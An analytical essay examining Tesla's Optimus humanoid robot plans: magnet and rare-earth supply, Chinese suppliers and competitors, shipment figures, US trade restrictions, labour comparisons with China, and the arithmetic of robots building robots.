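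The cost of the magnets is not a serious problem either, and Tesla's main risk is that it cannot get them. Johnston gives an average 2025 price of $69 a kilogram for the mixed oxide of the two metals, so each robot would need about $100 worth. The IEA estimates that rare earths make up around 40% of a magnet's cost, which puts the magnets in one robot at roughly $250. Dysprosium and terbium would add to this, especially outside China, since the IEA found that they cost about five times as much in Europe. Even if the price of the mixed oxide tripled, each robot would cost only about $200 more.

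### America's new magnet plants

The largest American project belongs to MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium and praseodymium products for ten years. The guarantee protects MP if Chinese producers cut their prices. MP plans to make about 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year at first at its plant in Fort Worth, Texas, enough for 250,000 robots. It plans to expand that plant and to start up a second, larger one in Texas in 2028. Together, the two could make 10,000 tonnes a year.

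In November 2025 the Pentagon agreed to lend $620 million to Vulcan Elements, a start-up that also plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Noveon Magnetics has a plant in San Marcos, Texas, designed to make about 2,000 tonnes a year. If MP, Vulcan and Noveon all reach their targets, they will make 22,000 tonnes a year, and a million robots would use 18% of that.

Tesla would have to compete for those magnets. General Motors and Apple have already signed contracts with MP, and the Pentagon wants magnets for aircraft and missiles. But at 1,000 robots a week, Tesla's reported goal for the end of 2026, Optimus would need only about 200 tonnes a year. The American plants have time to expand before Tesla needs 4,000 tonnes, assuming they stay on schedule.

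So far the signs at MP are good. *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit* (Lazenby, 2026) reports that the company earned an unexpected adjusted profit in its latest quarter, helped by sales of rare earths used in magnets. But magnet-making is difficult to learn. Manufacturers often save dysprosium by diffusing it into the outer layer of each grain in the magnet instead of mixing it throughout. The IEA reports that only one company outside China supplies equipment for this, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* reports that China has also banned exports of its rare-earth processing technology since 2023.

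Heavy rare earths are an even weaker point. American companies produced small amounts in 2025, but none sustained commercial-scale production, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS 2026). At least five were developing plants. Until those plants are running, an American magnet may still contain Chinese dysprosium, and China could still delay the supply of the motors that run hottest.

Tesla's plan to build ten million robots a year would require 40,000 tonnes of magnets annually, containing about 12,000 tonnes of rare earths. All the projects that companies outside China had announced by early 2026 for making rare-earth metal, alloys and magnets add up to about 18,000 tonnes of rare-earth content by 2035. Optimus would take two thirds of that, leaving only a third for the electric cars and wind turbines that the projects mainly expect to supply. The Texas robot plant would therefore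 need either Chinese magnets or magnets from several plants that nobody has yet announced.

### Tesla's own refineries

Tesla has started refining some materials itself, though not rare earths. Musk told Patel that Tesla had finished building a lithium refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, and begun production there. He also described a nickel refinery in Austin that supplies material for cathodes, the positive electrodes of batteries. He said that these are the largest lithium and nickel refineries outside China, and that the cathode plant is the only one in America.

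The lithium plant could be useful to the United States as a whole, which imports more than half of the lithium it uses, according to the USGS. But it makes little difference to Optimus. Tesla has said it designed the refinery to supply lithium for about 50 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year, and a million robots with 2.3-kilowatt-hour batteries would need 2.3 gigawatt-hours, less than 5% of that.

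The refineries show that Tesla can enter an industry that China dominates, but they cost more than Chinese ones. The IEA finds that refineries outside the dominant country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Musk wants to build many more refineries and have robots do the work he says America lacks people for.

### Does Optimus really have no supply chain?

Musk told Patel that Optimus has no existing supply chain. The only exception he could think of was capacitors, which Tesla was perhaps not making itself yet.

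In September 2026 Chinese media reported that a Tesla team had arrived in Ningbo, an industrial city near Shanghai, to inspect factories before mass production of Optimus, and that Tesla had placed orders with suppliers. An unnamed industry source told The Paper, a Shanghai news site, that the team was inspecting Tuopu, Sanhua and Joyson, and that all three already had Optimus orders of varying size. The three companies also supply parts for Tesla's cars.

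The companies did not confirm the inspections. When Hu phoned them as an investor, a Tuopu employee said the company had received no notice of an inspection. Sanhua's representative did not know of one either, and Joyson's declined to discuss customers. Yicai Global's *Chinese Tesla Suppliers Pare Gains After Denying Knowledge of Optimus Factory Checks* (2026) reports that Tuopu's shares rose almost 7% on the rumour, then lost more than half of that gain after the denials. Shareholders in such suppliers have a reason to spread stories about Tesla orders, so claims from unnamed sources deserve some caution.

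Tuopu's employee also told Hu that Tesla's engineers regularly work at Tuopu's Ningbo plant on both cars and robots, and that the two companies cooperate on rotary, linear and hand actuators. Sanhua's representative said the company was developing joint actuators with a large customer, but did not name the customer. Tuopu's account is the best public evidence that Chinese companies help develop the most important parts of Optimus, because it comes from a supplier rather than from rumour.

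Tesla is also looking elsewhere in Asia for parts. *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up* (Zafar, 2026) describes a June 2026 report in a Taiwanese newspaper that companies in Taiwan would supply harmonic reducers and complete joint modules for robots built in California and Texas.

Musk's claim is true in the narrow sense that no supplier had a finished Optimus actuator to sell, and McKinsey agrees that the industry has no general supplier of robot actuators. But the claim exaggerates how alone Tesla is. The Paper reports that Tuopu already supplies joint actuators and hands to the Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Unitree, and that Sanhua's customers include Unitree and UBTech. Both suppliers had production lines and experienced engineers when Tesla needed them. They can also use what they learn from making Optimus parts to improve the parts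 they sell to its rivals, unless Tesla's contracts prevent it.

Tesla may be trying to deal with this. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ, the inspectors were checking whether suppliers would work exclusively for Tesla and could make every part to the same standard, and some of the inspectors' work concerned moving production to American factories. Tesla China declined to comment. If the suppliers move, Tesla will get actuators from American plants that probably use Chinese machinery and know-how. Most of the magnets inside would still come from China until plants like MP's can make enough.

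## Can America compete with China in humanoid robots?

Most humanoids delivered to customers come from China. TechNode (2026) reports that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, and that the three largest suppliers were all Chinese. The 2026 figures in the table below come from another research firm, Counterpoint, and 杨 (2026) breaks them down in *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Leju's 2025 figure and the higher of the two figures for Unitree and for the total come from a ranking by the website Visual Capitalist, which Jason reproduces in *Who’s actually shipping humanoid robots?*.

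| Maker | Country | Shipped in 2025 | Shipped January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | 5,168 | 9,700 |
| Unitree | China | 4,200 or 5,500 | Over 7,000 |
| Galbot | China | No figure | Over 1,100 |
| UBTech | China | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Leju | China | 500 | 650 |
| Figure AI, Agility, Tesla | US | About 150 each | Outside the top five |
| All makers | | 13,000 or 14,500 | Over 22,000 |

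Humanoid robot shipments sped up over the summer. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 from July to September, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Five Chinese companies accounted for 85% of them, as Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports.

Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. For the first half of 2026, the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global estimated about 19,100 worldwide, according to GDN Online, while the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. Chinese industry groups claim far more. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites one that put Chinese shipments alone at over 30,000, and *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another. Definitions probably explain part of the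 difference. Counterpoint includes robots from Galbot and AgiBot that have two arms on a wheeled base, so a count limited to robots with legs would be lower. The research firms' range of 19,000 to 25,000 seems safer, although they too rely partly on what companies tell them.

Reports based on IDC's data also give two different figures for China's share. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) puts it at 77.9%, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) puts it at 95%. Both could be right if buyers in China received 77.9% of the robots and Chinese companies made 95% of them. In that case, Chinese companies would have exported about 4,000 humanoids in six months.

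These counts probably miss most of Tesla's robots, because a robot that stays in its maker's own factory usually isn't counted as a shipment. Tesla was reportedly making several hundred robots a week by August. At 300 a week, it would have built about 2,600 in August and September, more than the 2,400 that Counterpoint's figures leave for all companies outside the top five in the whole quarter. AgiBot's 9,700 robots in six months come to about 370 a week, so Tesla may already be building robots about as fast as AgiBot did in the spring, although AgiBot had customers for its robots.

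### What the Chinese robots cost

Patel was probably thinking of Unitree's two small models when he asked Musk about Chinese humanoids that sell for "like $6K or $13K". Unitree launched the R1 at $5,900 in July 2025 and listed the G1 from $13,500 later that year. The R1 is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 25 kilograms. The G1 is about 10 centimetres taller and 10 kilograms heavier, and its basic version has no working hands.

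Musk answered that Optimus is a different kind of product because it is bigger, is more dexterous and has "a lot of intelligence". He told Patel it would therefore cost more than "a small robot that is not intelligent". When Collison added that it would be more capable, Musk said, "But not a lot more", apparently still talking about the price. He expected the cost to fall quickly once Optimus robots were building other Optimus robots.

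He is right about the R1 and the G1, but Unitree also makes a full-size robot. Its H2 is 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 70 kilograms, the same as Optimus. Unitree listed the basic version at $29,900 in early 2026, already within the $20,000 to $30,000 range that Musk has said Optimus should eventually sell for. The H2 does not have a hand like the one Tesla is trying to build.

The lowest advertised prices also understate what customers pay. Humanoids brought in more than half of Unitree's 1.71 billion yuan of revenue in 2025, according to a report by Aichi Prefecture's Shanghai office. Spread over 5,500 robots, that is more than $20,000 each, presumably because laboratories buy versions with better hands and access to the software. AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 was close to $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue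 growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 for each humanoid it shipped, but some of the money came from other products and services, so the average robot cost less. The gap between Chinese prices and Musk's target is much smaller than Patel's figures suggest.

### Who buys them, and is it a bubble?

Few of these robots do factory work. According to 杨, more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research, education and the recording of training data. About 19% went to guiding visitors and customers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Counterpoint put total shipments at 22,000, so factories around the world received only about 2,900 humanoids in those six months.

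Smart Analytics Global reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, according to TechNode (2026). The two firms may be classifying the same robots differently. Event companies in China rent AgiBot's small X2 robots for shows, for example, and a robot that dances at a shop opening could count as either entertainment or commercial use. DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public venues provided most of the growth in the third quarter.

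Some Chinese robots are doing real factory work. AgiBot's robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and, through a partnership with Joyson, car parts. Joyson is also reportedly one of the companies with Optimus orders. In March 2026, the battery maker CATL formally accepted a production line that uses Galbot's robots. UBTech, which sells mostly to carmakers and electronics factories, raised its 2026 forecast for its Walker S robots to 5,000, from 2,000 to 3,000 previously.

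The Chinese state supports demand as well as supply. In 2025 a subsidiary of the state-owned phone company China Mobile ordered 124 million yuan's worth of robots from AgiBot and Unitree, and UBTech won a 264-million-yuan contract to deploy humanoids at border crossings with Vietnam. At training centres around the country, people use Leju's robots to record data. These centres serve much the same purpose as Tesla's planned Optimus Academy, but several companies and local governments share the cost.

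In November 2025, Li Chao, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. She said that China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and that too many near-identical products could squeeze out research. Shipments have grown several times over since then, and Unitree earned a net profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. But laboratories and event companies will buy only a limited number of robots. If factories do not start buying in large numbers, many of the 150 companies will probably fail. The survivors could then hire the failed companies' engineers and use their suppliers, as happened in China's solar industry, so a crash would not necessarily help America.

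### Does America lack the people?

Musk's case for Optimus as a national project begins with his claim that China has four times America's population. Even if each person produced the same amount, he told Patel, America would make only a quarter as much as China. He added that the American birth rate has been below replacement since about 1971 and that deaths will soon outnumber births. He concluded that America could not compete "on the human front" but that robots gave it a chance.

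The population figure is right. China had 1.405 billion people at the end of 2025 and the United States about 342 million, a ratio of 4.1. But the trend favours America. Deaths have exceeded births in China since 2022. Its population shrank by 3.4 million in 2025, while America's was still growing. The United Nations expects the ratio to fall to about 3.3 by 2050. China may need robots to replace retiring workers even more than America does.

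In factories, China's advantage is much larger than four to one. Its 2023 economic census counted about 105 million manufacturing workers, compared with about 12.7 million in America. Official surveys put the average Chinese working week at about 49 hours, while American factory workers average about 40. China therefore has roughly ten times as many hours of factory labour as America.

Musk's suggestion that the Chinese may also be more productive is harder to defend. According to World Bank figures for 2024, Chinese manufacturing added about $4.7 trillion of value and American manufacturing about $2.9 trillion. That is about $44,000 per worker in China and $230,000 in America. These figures overstate America's lead because the same goods often sell for less in China. But although China made about three times as many vehicles as America that year, it had eight times as many factory workers,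 which still doesn't suggest higher productivity per person.

The United States would need roughly 77 million humanoid robots to close the gap with China in factory hours. This assumes that each robot works at half a person's speed for 120 hours a week, and so does 60 hours' worth of human work. Building that many would take Tesla 77 years at a million a year, or almost eight years at ten million a year, if none wore out. Musk spoke of "tens of millions of units a year", which is about the right scale, but the first million robots would add the equivalent of only about 1.5 million American workers.

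China is also automating its factories. It installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while America installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But the two countries installed almost the same number of robots per factory worker.

A general shortage of people does not explain why America has not built more ore refineries, although Musk used them as an example of the need for robots. He said America could build refineries with people but "you just run out of humans". MP Materials, which has a rare-earth mine, a refinery and a new magnet plant, had about 800 employees at the end of 2024, so even 50 companies of that size would need only about 40,000 people. The plants cost more to build and run in America, though Optimus might lower that cost, and few Americans have experience of the chemistry.

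### Is electricity a better measure?

Musk also compared the two countries by electricity, which he considers a reasonable proxy for the real economy. He predicted that China's output would pass three times America's in 2026. In 2025 China used about 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours, about 2.4 times the roughly 4.4 trillion that America generated. Even if American output stayed flat, China would have to increase its own by 27% in 2026 to reach three times as much. Its electricity use grew by 5% in 2025. If it keeps growing at that rate and America's output grows by 2% a year, China will reach three times American output in about eight years. Musk's forecast for 2026 is almost certainly wrong, though he was right that China's lead is growing.

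Electricity use is also an unreliable guide to industrial capacity. Industry uses nearly two thirds of China's electricity but only about a quarter of America's, and Chinese industry uses about six times as much in total. Yet what China's factories make is worth only about 1.6 times as much as what America's make. Much of the gap between these two ratios comes from steel, aluminium and other heavy industries that use a lot of power.

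A million humanoid robots working around the clock at an average of 300 watts each would use 0.3 gigawatts of electricity, less than a thousandth of what America uses on average. The data centres that train the robots could need far more, and so could the new refineries and parts factories. China's ability to add power plants quickly would help it most with these facilities.

### Would China's head start last?

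Patel argued that if skilled labour determines who can build humanoids, as Musk had claimed, China will build more of them because it has more skilled labour. China therefore "gets the Optimi future first", he said. ("Optimi" is Musk's plural of Optimus.) Its extra robots would then build still more robots, compounding its lead. Musk first answered, "Well, we'll see. Maybe." He then said that Tesla could close this recursive loop quickly, with a small number of robots.

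Arithmetic helps show what they disagree about. Suppose China has 20 times as many robots as America and both numbers double every year. The ratio stays at 20 to one, and the absolute gap doubles every year. But if America's number doubles every six months while China's still doubles every year, America catches up after about four years and four months. A head start therefore matters less than growth rates if one country can keep growing much faster.

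For Patel to be right, skilled workers and nearby suppliers must continue to limit production, and the robots that China makes now must lead to robots that can do factory work. The first condition seems likely to hold for the next few years, since China has experienced makers of gears, motors and screws, some of whom also work for Tesla. The second is less certain. Most of China's current robots add nothing directly to its manufacturing capacity, because they do things like dance in shopping centres. Even so, their makers are learning how to produce robots cheaply and keep them running. AgiBot had made 20,000 robots by September 2026. Tesla's Fremont line could match that in a week at full speed, so China's lead in numbers could disappear quickly, but the line is still far from that speed.

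For Musk to be right, Optimus must become good enough to do most of the work of building robots before its Chinese rivals do, and Tesla must keep that lead long enough for it to compound. Keeping the lead is the hardest part to believe. Musk says competitors study Tesla's videos frame by frame, and Tesla's Chinese suppliers also work with its rivals. America has an advantage in the most advanced chips, which China still cannot make in large numbers, and this could slow the training of Chinese robots. But Patel's argument seems stronger unless American robots learn to do factory work much sooner than Chinese ones. Musk came close to agreeing when he said, "In the absence of breakthrough innovations in the US, China will utterly dominate."

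### How Washington has restricted foreign robots

The strictest American measure so far came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before companies can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026 it stopped approving new models of foreign-produced mobile robots, including humanoids. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) quotes the government's finding that foreign powers could use such robots to watch Americans or take control of them remotely. Previously approved models can stay on sale, and owners can keep using their robots, according to the FCC's fact sheet (2026). The measure does not apply to purchases by the federal government.

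Until at least January 2029, a waiver allows older Chinese models to receive software updates that protect consumers, but it does not cover hardware changes. Chinese companies improve their hardware quickly, so the models they can sell in America will become increasingly outdated.

The ban could also apply to American robots. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless it passes a test from the Buy American rules. Its manufacturer must build it in the United States, and American parts must account for more than 65% of its total parts cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allies such as Japan count as foreign.

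This matters for Optimus because actuators make up 40% to 60% of a typical humanoid's bill of materials. If Tesla imported them all from China or Taiwan, the robot would fail the test, even if it were assembled in Fremont. Buy American rules generally count only the parts that go directly into the finished product, so an actuator made in Texas should count as American even if its gears and magnets are Chinese. Tesla and its suppliers have a strong reason to move actuator production to America, but less reason to replace the Chinese parts inside the actuators.

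The test also depends on where a company builds its robots, regardless of who owns it. Unitree could therefore sell new models in America if it opened a factory there and bought enough American parts. A company that fails the test can ask the Department of War for an exemption, but it has to apply by 1 January 2028 and submit plans for hiring and investment in America. Tesla expects to start delivering Optimus to outside companies just before that deadline, so it needs to know soon whether the robot will pass.

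Chinese robots already face some American tariffs, and more could follow. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots and industrial machinery under Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*. On 28 October 2026, in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), Trump found that the imports pose such a threat but ordered 180 days of trade talks, which will end in late April 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that tariffs are possible after that.

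Congress has also considered restrictions. In March 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, introduced the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese ground robots, including humanoids. That would fill the gap the FCC left for government purchases. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

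American robot makers have asked for a national robotics strategy with tax incentives and government purchases. China already has something close to one. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 supports humanoids, and in 2025 it announced a state-backed fund that aims to raise about a trillion yuan for robotics, AI and other advanced technology.

### Would protection help?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the economic case in June 2026, when he told executives, "We don't want state subsidized robotics attacking us in America", according to AsiaOne's *US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). In Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026), Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology association, replied that the robots sell because they are competitive. Unitree's high margins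 partly support him, since a company that depended on subsidies to sell below cost would not usually earn them. But state-backed customers helped the Chinese companies reach the volumes that made their robots cheap.

Some evidence supports the security concern. In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take over several Unitree models, and an infected robot could spread the attack to others nearby. But American robots can have similar flaws, and the FCC's test measures the cost of parts without checking whether the software is secure.

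Protection could help suppliers most. An American maker of gears or screws will not build a production line without reliable orders, and a rule that 65% of the parts must be American gives robot makers a reason to place those orders. Bob Little, a former robotics strategist at the technology company Novanta, said the lack of American sensors, actuators and precision gears worried him most, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

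But tariffs on parts would hurt the robot makers that Washington wants to help. One estimate put the cost of parts for the second version of Optimus at $55,000. If foreign parts make up a third of that, a 25% tariff would add about $4,600 to each robot. Tariffs on machinery would also make it more expensive to equip new factories for gears and magnets. American universities do much of their humanoid research on Unitree robots, and new models will now be harder for them to get.

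Neither a ban nor a tariff would help Tesla sell robots in China or in other countries where Chinese companies compete freely. Musk told Patel that tariffs can be justified when another country subsidises its producers, but he doubted the government could do much more. For America to lead, its companies would still have to make a robot that factories want to buy. The FCC's ban gives them a few years to do that without new Chinese models competing at home.

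## Can robots build robots?

Robots have helped to build other robots since the early 1980s. In some factories, industrial arms move and join parts for new arms, while people maintain the machines and do whatever the arms cannot. Musk's plan for catching up with China requires robots to do nearly all the work of making robots, so that the number produced no longer depends on how many people Tesla and its suppliers can hire.

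Closure is how much of the work and parts needed to build a machine can come from machines of the same kind. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) gives the example of a robot that only has to push a fuse into an otherwise complete copy of itself. The robot has technically reproduced, but its closure is very low because somebody else did almost all of the work.

A figure for closure means little without a unit. The chips in a robot weigh very little, so a factory could make 99% of each robot by weight and still need chips from Taiwan to finish one. For Musk's argument, the most useful unit is hours of human work, because he wants robots to make up for a shortage of people.

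### Why partial automation gives little

Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work and robots take over 20 of them. People now spend 80 hours on each product, so the same workforce can make 100/80, or 1.25, times as many. In general, if robots do a share f of the work and people still limit production, output per person rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f):

| Share of the work robots do | Output per person |
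|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Musk guessed that version 3 of Optimus would do 10% to 20% of the human work at a Gigafactory, which puts it in the first two rows. He told Patel that Tesla would increase its headcount and that the number of cars and robots it makes per person would "increase dramatically". Doing that share of the work would raise output per person by 11% to 25%, which would be valuable to any carmaker but not dramatic. If Tesla also hired 10% more people, its output would rise by at most 38%, and it would have to hire again to grow further.

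The table also shows why the last few tasks matter so much. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies output per person by ten, as much as going from zero to 90%. The tasks that robots learn last will probably be the ones that need the most dexterous hands.

A Gigafactory also does only part of the work. Agility Robotics plans to employ 500 people at its Oregon plant when the plant makes 10,000 robots a year, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is 100 hours of labor per robot, though a larger plant should need fewer.

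The hours that go into the parts are harder to count. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to make, 60% of that goes to wages, from mining to assembly, and the average wage is $30 an hour. The robot then takes 1,000 hours of human work, a tenth of which is assembly. Even if robots did all of the assembly, output per person across the supply chain would rise by only about 11%.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. He expects that engineers would probably have automated that task too by then.

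His arithmetic is right, but he assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining work. A warehouse worker cannot quickly become a toolmaker or a chip engineer. Tesla's Texas plant also has a planned capacity of ten million robots a year. Even if robots did 90% of the 1,000 hours, that output would take 500,000 people working full time.

### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's lunar factory

On 3 February 2026, two days before the interview came out, Musk made a much bolder claim than the 10% to 20% figure. He wrote on X that Optimus would be "the first Von Neumann machine", able to build a civilisation by itself on any viable planet (Shaikh, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Tesla's Optimus Can Build Civilization On Any Planet*). Another planet would have no suppliers, so closure would have to be 100%.

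The mathematician John von Neumann studied in the 1940s whether a machine could build a copy of itself even in principle. One common objection was that the machine would need a complete description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. In von Neumann's design, the machine avoids this by using its description in two different ways:

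1. The machine reads instructions from a tape and reaches into a "sea" of spare parts. It checks each part it picks up and throws back the wrong ones.
2. It joins the right parts together until it has a duplicate of itself with a blank tape.
3. It copies its own tape onto the blank one, without interpreting what it copies.
4. It switches the duplicate on.

Von Neumann described this machine only informally, but he later worked out a rigorous version on an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours. He showed that a pattern of squares could act as a computer, build any pattern its instructions described, and therefore build itself.

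This settled the question of logic, but the first machine is given its parts, which, as NASA points out, are already fairly advanced. An Optimus on an assembly line would be in much the same position, with parts coming from the Japanese, Chinese and Swedish suppliers that McKinsey lists.

The NASA team tried to design a factory that would make its own parts. A rocket would land a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, and the seed would grow using only lunar soil and sunlight. In the plan described by Freitas and Zachary (1981), five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a circular pit around the factory and bring the soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. One part of the factory turns these elements into components and electronics, and another assembles the components into machines, including those that extend the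 factory.

To improve closure, the team proposed that engineers list everything the factory needs, find what it cannot make, and add a machine or change the design to fill the gap. They would then have to repeat the process, because any new machine needs parts of its own. The team also distinguished qualitative closure, the ability to make every kind of part, from quantitative closure, the ability to make enough of each.

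A proof of full closure would need a list of every screw, spring and rod in the factory. Musk says that Optimus alone has about 10,000 unique items, and the list would also have to include the machines that make those items and the machines that make those machines. Designers usually aim for partial closure instead and import a few components that are light but hard to make, which they call "vitamins". Chips are the standard example. Vitamins make the problem much easier, but whoever supplies them controls how fast the factory can grow.

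The team wanted NASA to have such a factory working on the Moon early in the 21st century. Nobody has built even a small one that makes most of its own parts from raw materials.

### Robots that assemble robots at Fanuc

On Earth, Japan was already trying something similar. Freitas and Zachary report that a government study in the mid-1970s forecast a factory where ten people would do the work of about 750, and which might eventually be capable of "self-reproduction". In 1980 Fanuc, which makes industrial robots and controls for machine tools, announced a plant near Mount Fuji where robots would make other robots with almost no human help. It planned to start with 100 staff and about $70 million of output a year. Within five years it expected output to reach $300 million with 200 staff, less than a tenth of the workforce an ordinary machine factory would need.

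Freitas and Zachary expected that robots would make robots cheaper, that people would find more uses for cheaper robots, and that the extra demand would pay for still more automation. Musk told Patel something similar 45 years later about the falling cost of Optimus.

Fanuc's plants are highly automated. In 2017 McKinsey described one where only four people per shift supervised the robots that were making robots. But using robots to build robots has not led to rapid growth in output. The world made about 570,000 robot arms in 2025, and production has been doubling about every eight years, according to Denain and Rivière.

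One reason is that Fanuc's closure is incomplete. It makes its own motors and controls but buys many of its precision reducers from specialists such as Nabtesco, along with steel, bearings and chips. People still design the robots, repair the production machines and deal with anything unexpected. The figure of four people per shift therefore reflects closure on only one factory floor, and closure for the whole robot is far lower.

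The other reason is demand. Setting up an industrial arm for a job often costs more than the arm itself, so making arms more cheaply did not create unlimited uses for them. This limit may not apply to humanoids, because setup would cost almost nothing if Optimus could learn a new job from a video, as Musk promises.

### Do humanoids build humanoids yet?

So far there are more plans than results. Figure AI said in 2025 that its own robots would carry materials and help with assembly at its BotQ factory. Apptronik and Jabil said they would test the Apollo robot on simple jobs in Jabil's factories, and that Apollo might eventually help build more Apollos. The Optimus robots in Tesla's plants still do pre-programmed tasks. None of these companies appears to have published how many hours its humanoids spend building humanoids, or what share of the work they do.

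Carrying parts to a workstation would be a natural first job for humanoids, since they already move boxes and sort components elsewhere. But robots would still do little of the work of building robots. If carrying takes 5% of the assembly hours, and assembly is a tenth of that work, humanoids that did all the carrying would supply 0.5% of the labour in a new robot.

The early production lines may have few other jobs suitable for humanoids. People on a modern line mostly do the jobs that ordinary robot arms and special-purpose machines can't do, such as plugging in floppy cables. Humanoids will have to become good at these jobs before they can replace the last people on the line.

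Denain and Rivière do not include robots building robots in their production forecasts. They expect it to matter eventually, but only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable robots.

### How fast could robots multiply?

Suppose that humanoids could do all the work, including making the parts and materials. The number of robots that each robot adds in a year would then be:

**(s × H ÷ h) − w**

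Here s is the share of its working time that a robot spends building robots, H is the hours it works per year, h is the robot-hours needed to make one new robot, including its parts and materials, and w is the share of robots that wear out each year. If every new robot starts work as soon as it is finished, the doubling time in years is about 0.69 divided by the resulting annual growth rate.

Suppose building a robot takes the 1,000 hours of human work estimated above, and robots work at half a person's speed, so h is 2,000. Each robot works 6,000 hours a year, or about 16 hours a day, and spends half of that time building robots. It lasts five years, so a fifth of the robots wear out each year. The first term is 0.5 × 6,000 ÷ 2,000, or 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 for the robots that wear out leaves 1.3 new robots per robot per year, so the number of robots doubles in a little over six months.

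The answer depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can yet check:

| Robot-hours per new robot | Robots last 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Doubles in 3 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 2,000 | 6 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| 6,000 | 28 months | No growth | Numbers shrink |

The bottom row is plausible. If the average wage along the supply chain were $10 an hour instead of $30, as it might be with many Asian suppliers, the same $30,000 of wages would pay for 3,000 hours of human work, or 6,000 robot-hours at half speed. A robot that lasted two years would have just enough time to build its replacement.

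Durability matters for the same reason. When a hand wears out, a robot has to make and fit a new one, which leaves less time for building additional robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker recalls a company whose robots worked perfectly well but were still not everywhere six years later. The speaker guesses that the robots needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that people had to maintain them, and that profit margins were thin.

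The formula can also be used to test Musk's answer that a "small number" of robots could make robot production self-sustaining. If assembly takes 100 hours of human work, or 200 robot-hours, then about 33,000 robots working on nothing else could assemble a million a year. That is close to the 30,000 that Musk might put in the Optimus Academy, so he could be right about assembly alone. To do all 2,000 hours, Tesla and its suppliers would need about 333,000 robots, many of them working in mines, refineries and gear factories that Tesla does not own.

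Even the slower results in the table are optimistic in one respect, because the formula includes only labour. A robot cannot grind a roller screw without a grinding machine, however much labour is available. For the number of robots to keep doubling, the machines, factories and power stations they depend on must double too.

### "The Industrial Explosion"

Hadshar and Davidson (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, try to include all of that equipment. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They start from the assumption that AI can already do people's mental work, and they expect physical production to speed up in three stages:

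1. AI directs human workers. Average workers and companies come closer to the performance of the best ones, and physical output rises about tenfold.
2. Robots take over the physical work as well, and fully automated factories build more robots and more factories.
3. Very small machines do the building. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

Musk's recursive loop is the second stage. Hadshar and Davidson estimate how long the first doubling would take in two ways, one of which compares what factories produce with what they contain. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so if they made only buildings and equipment, they could replace the whole stock in about two years. Hadshar and Davidson think good management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

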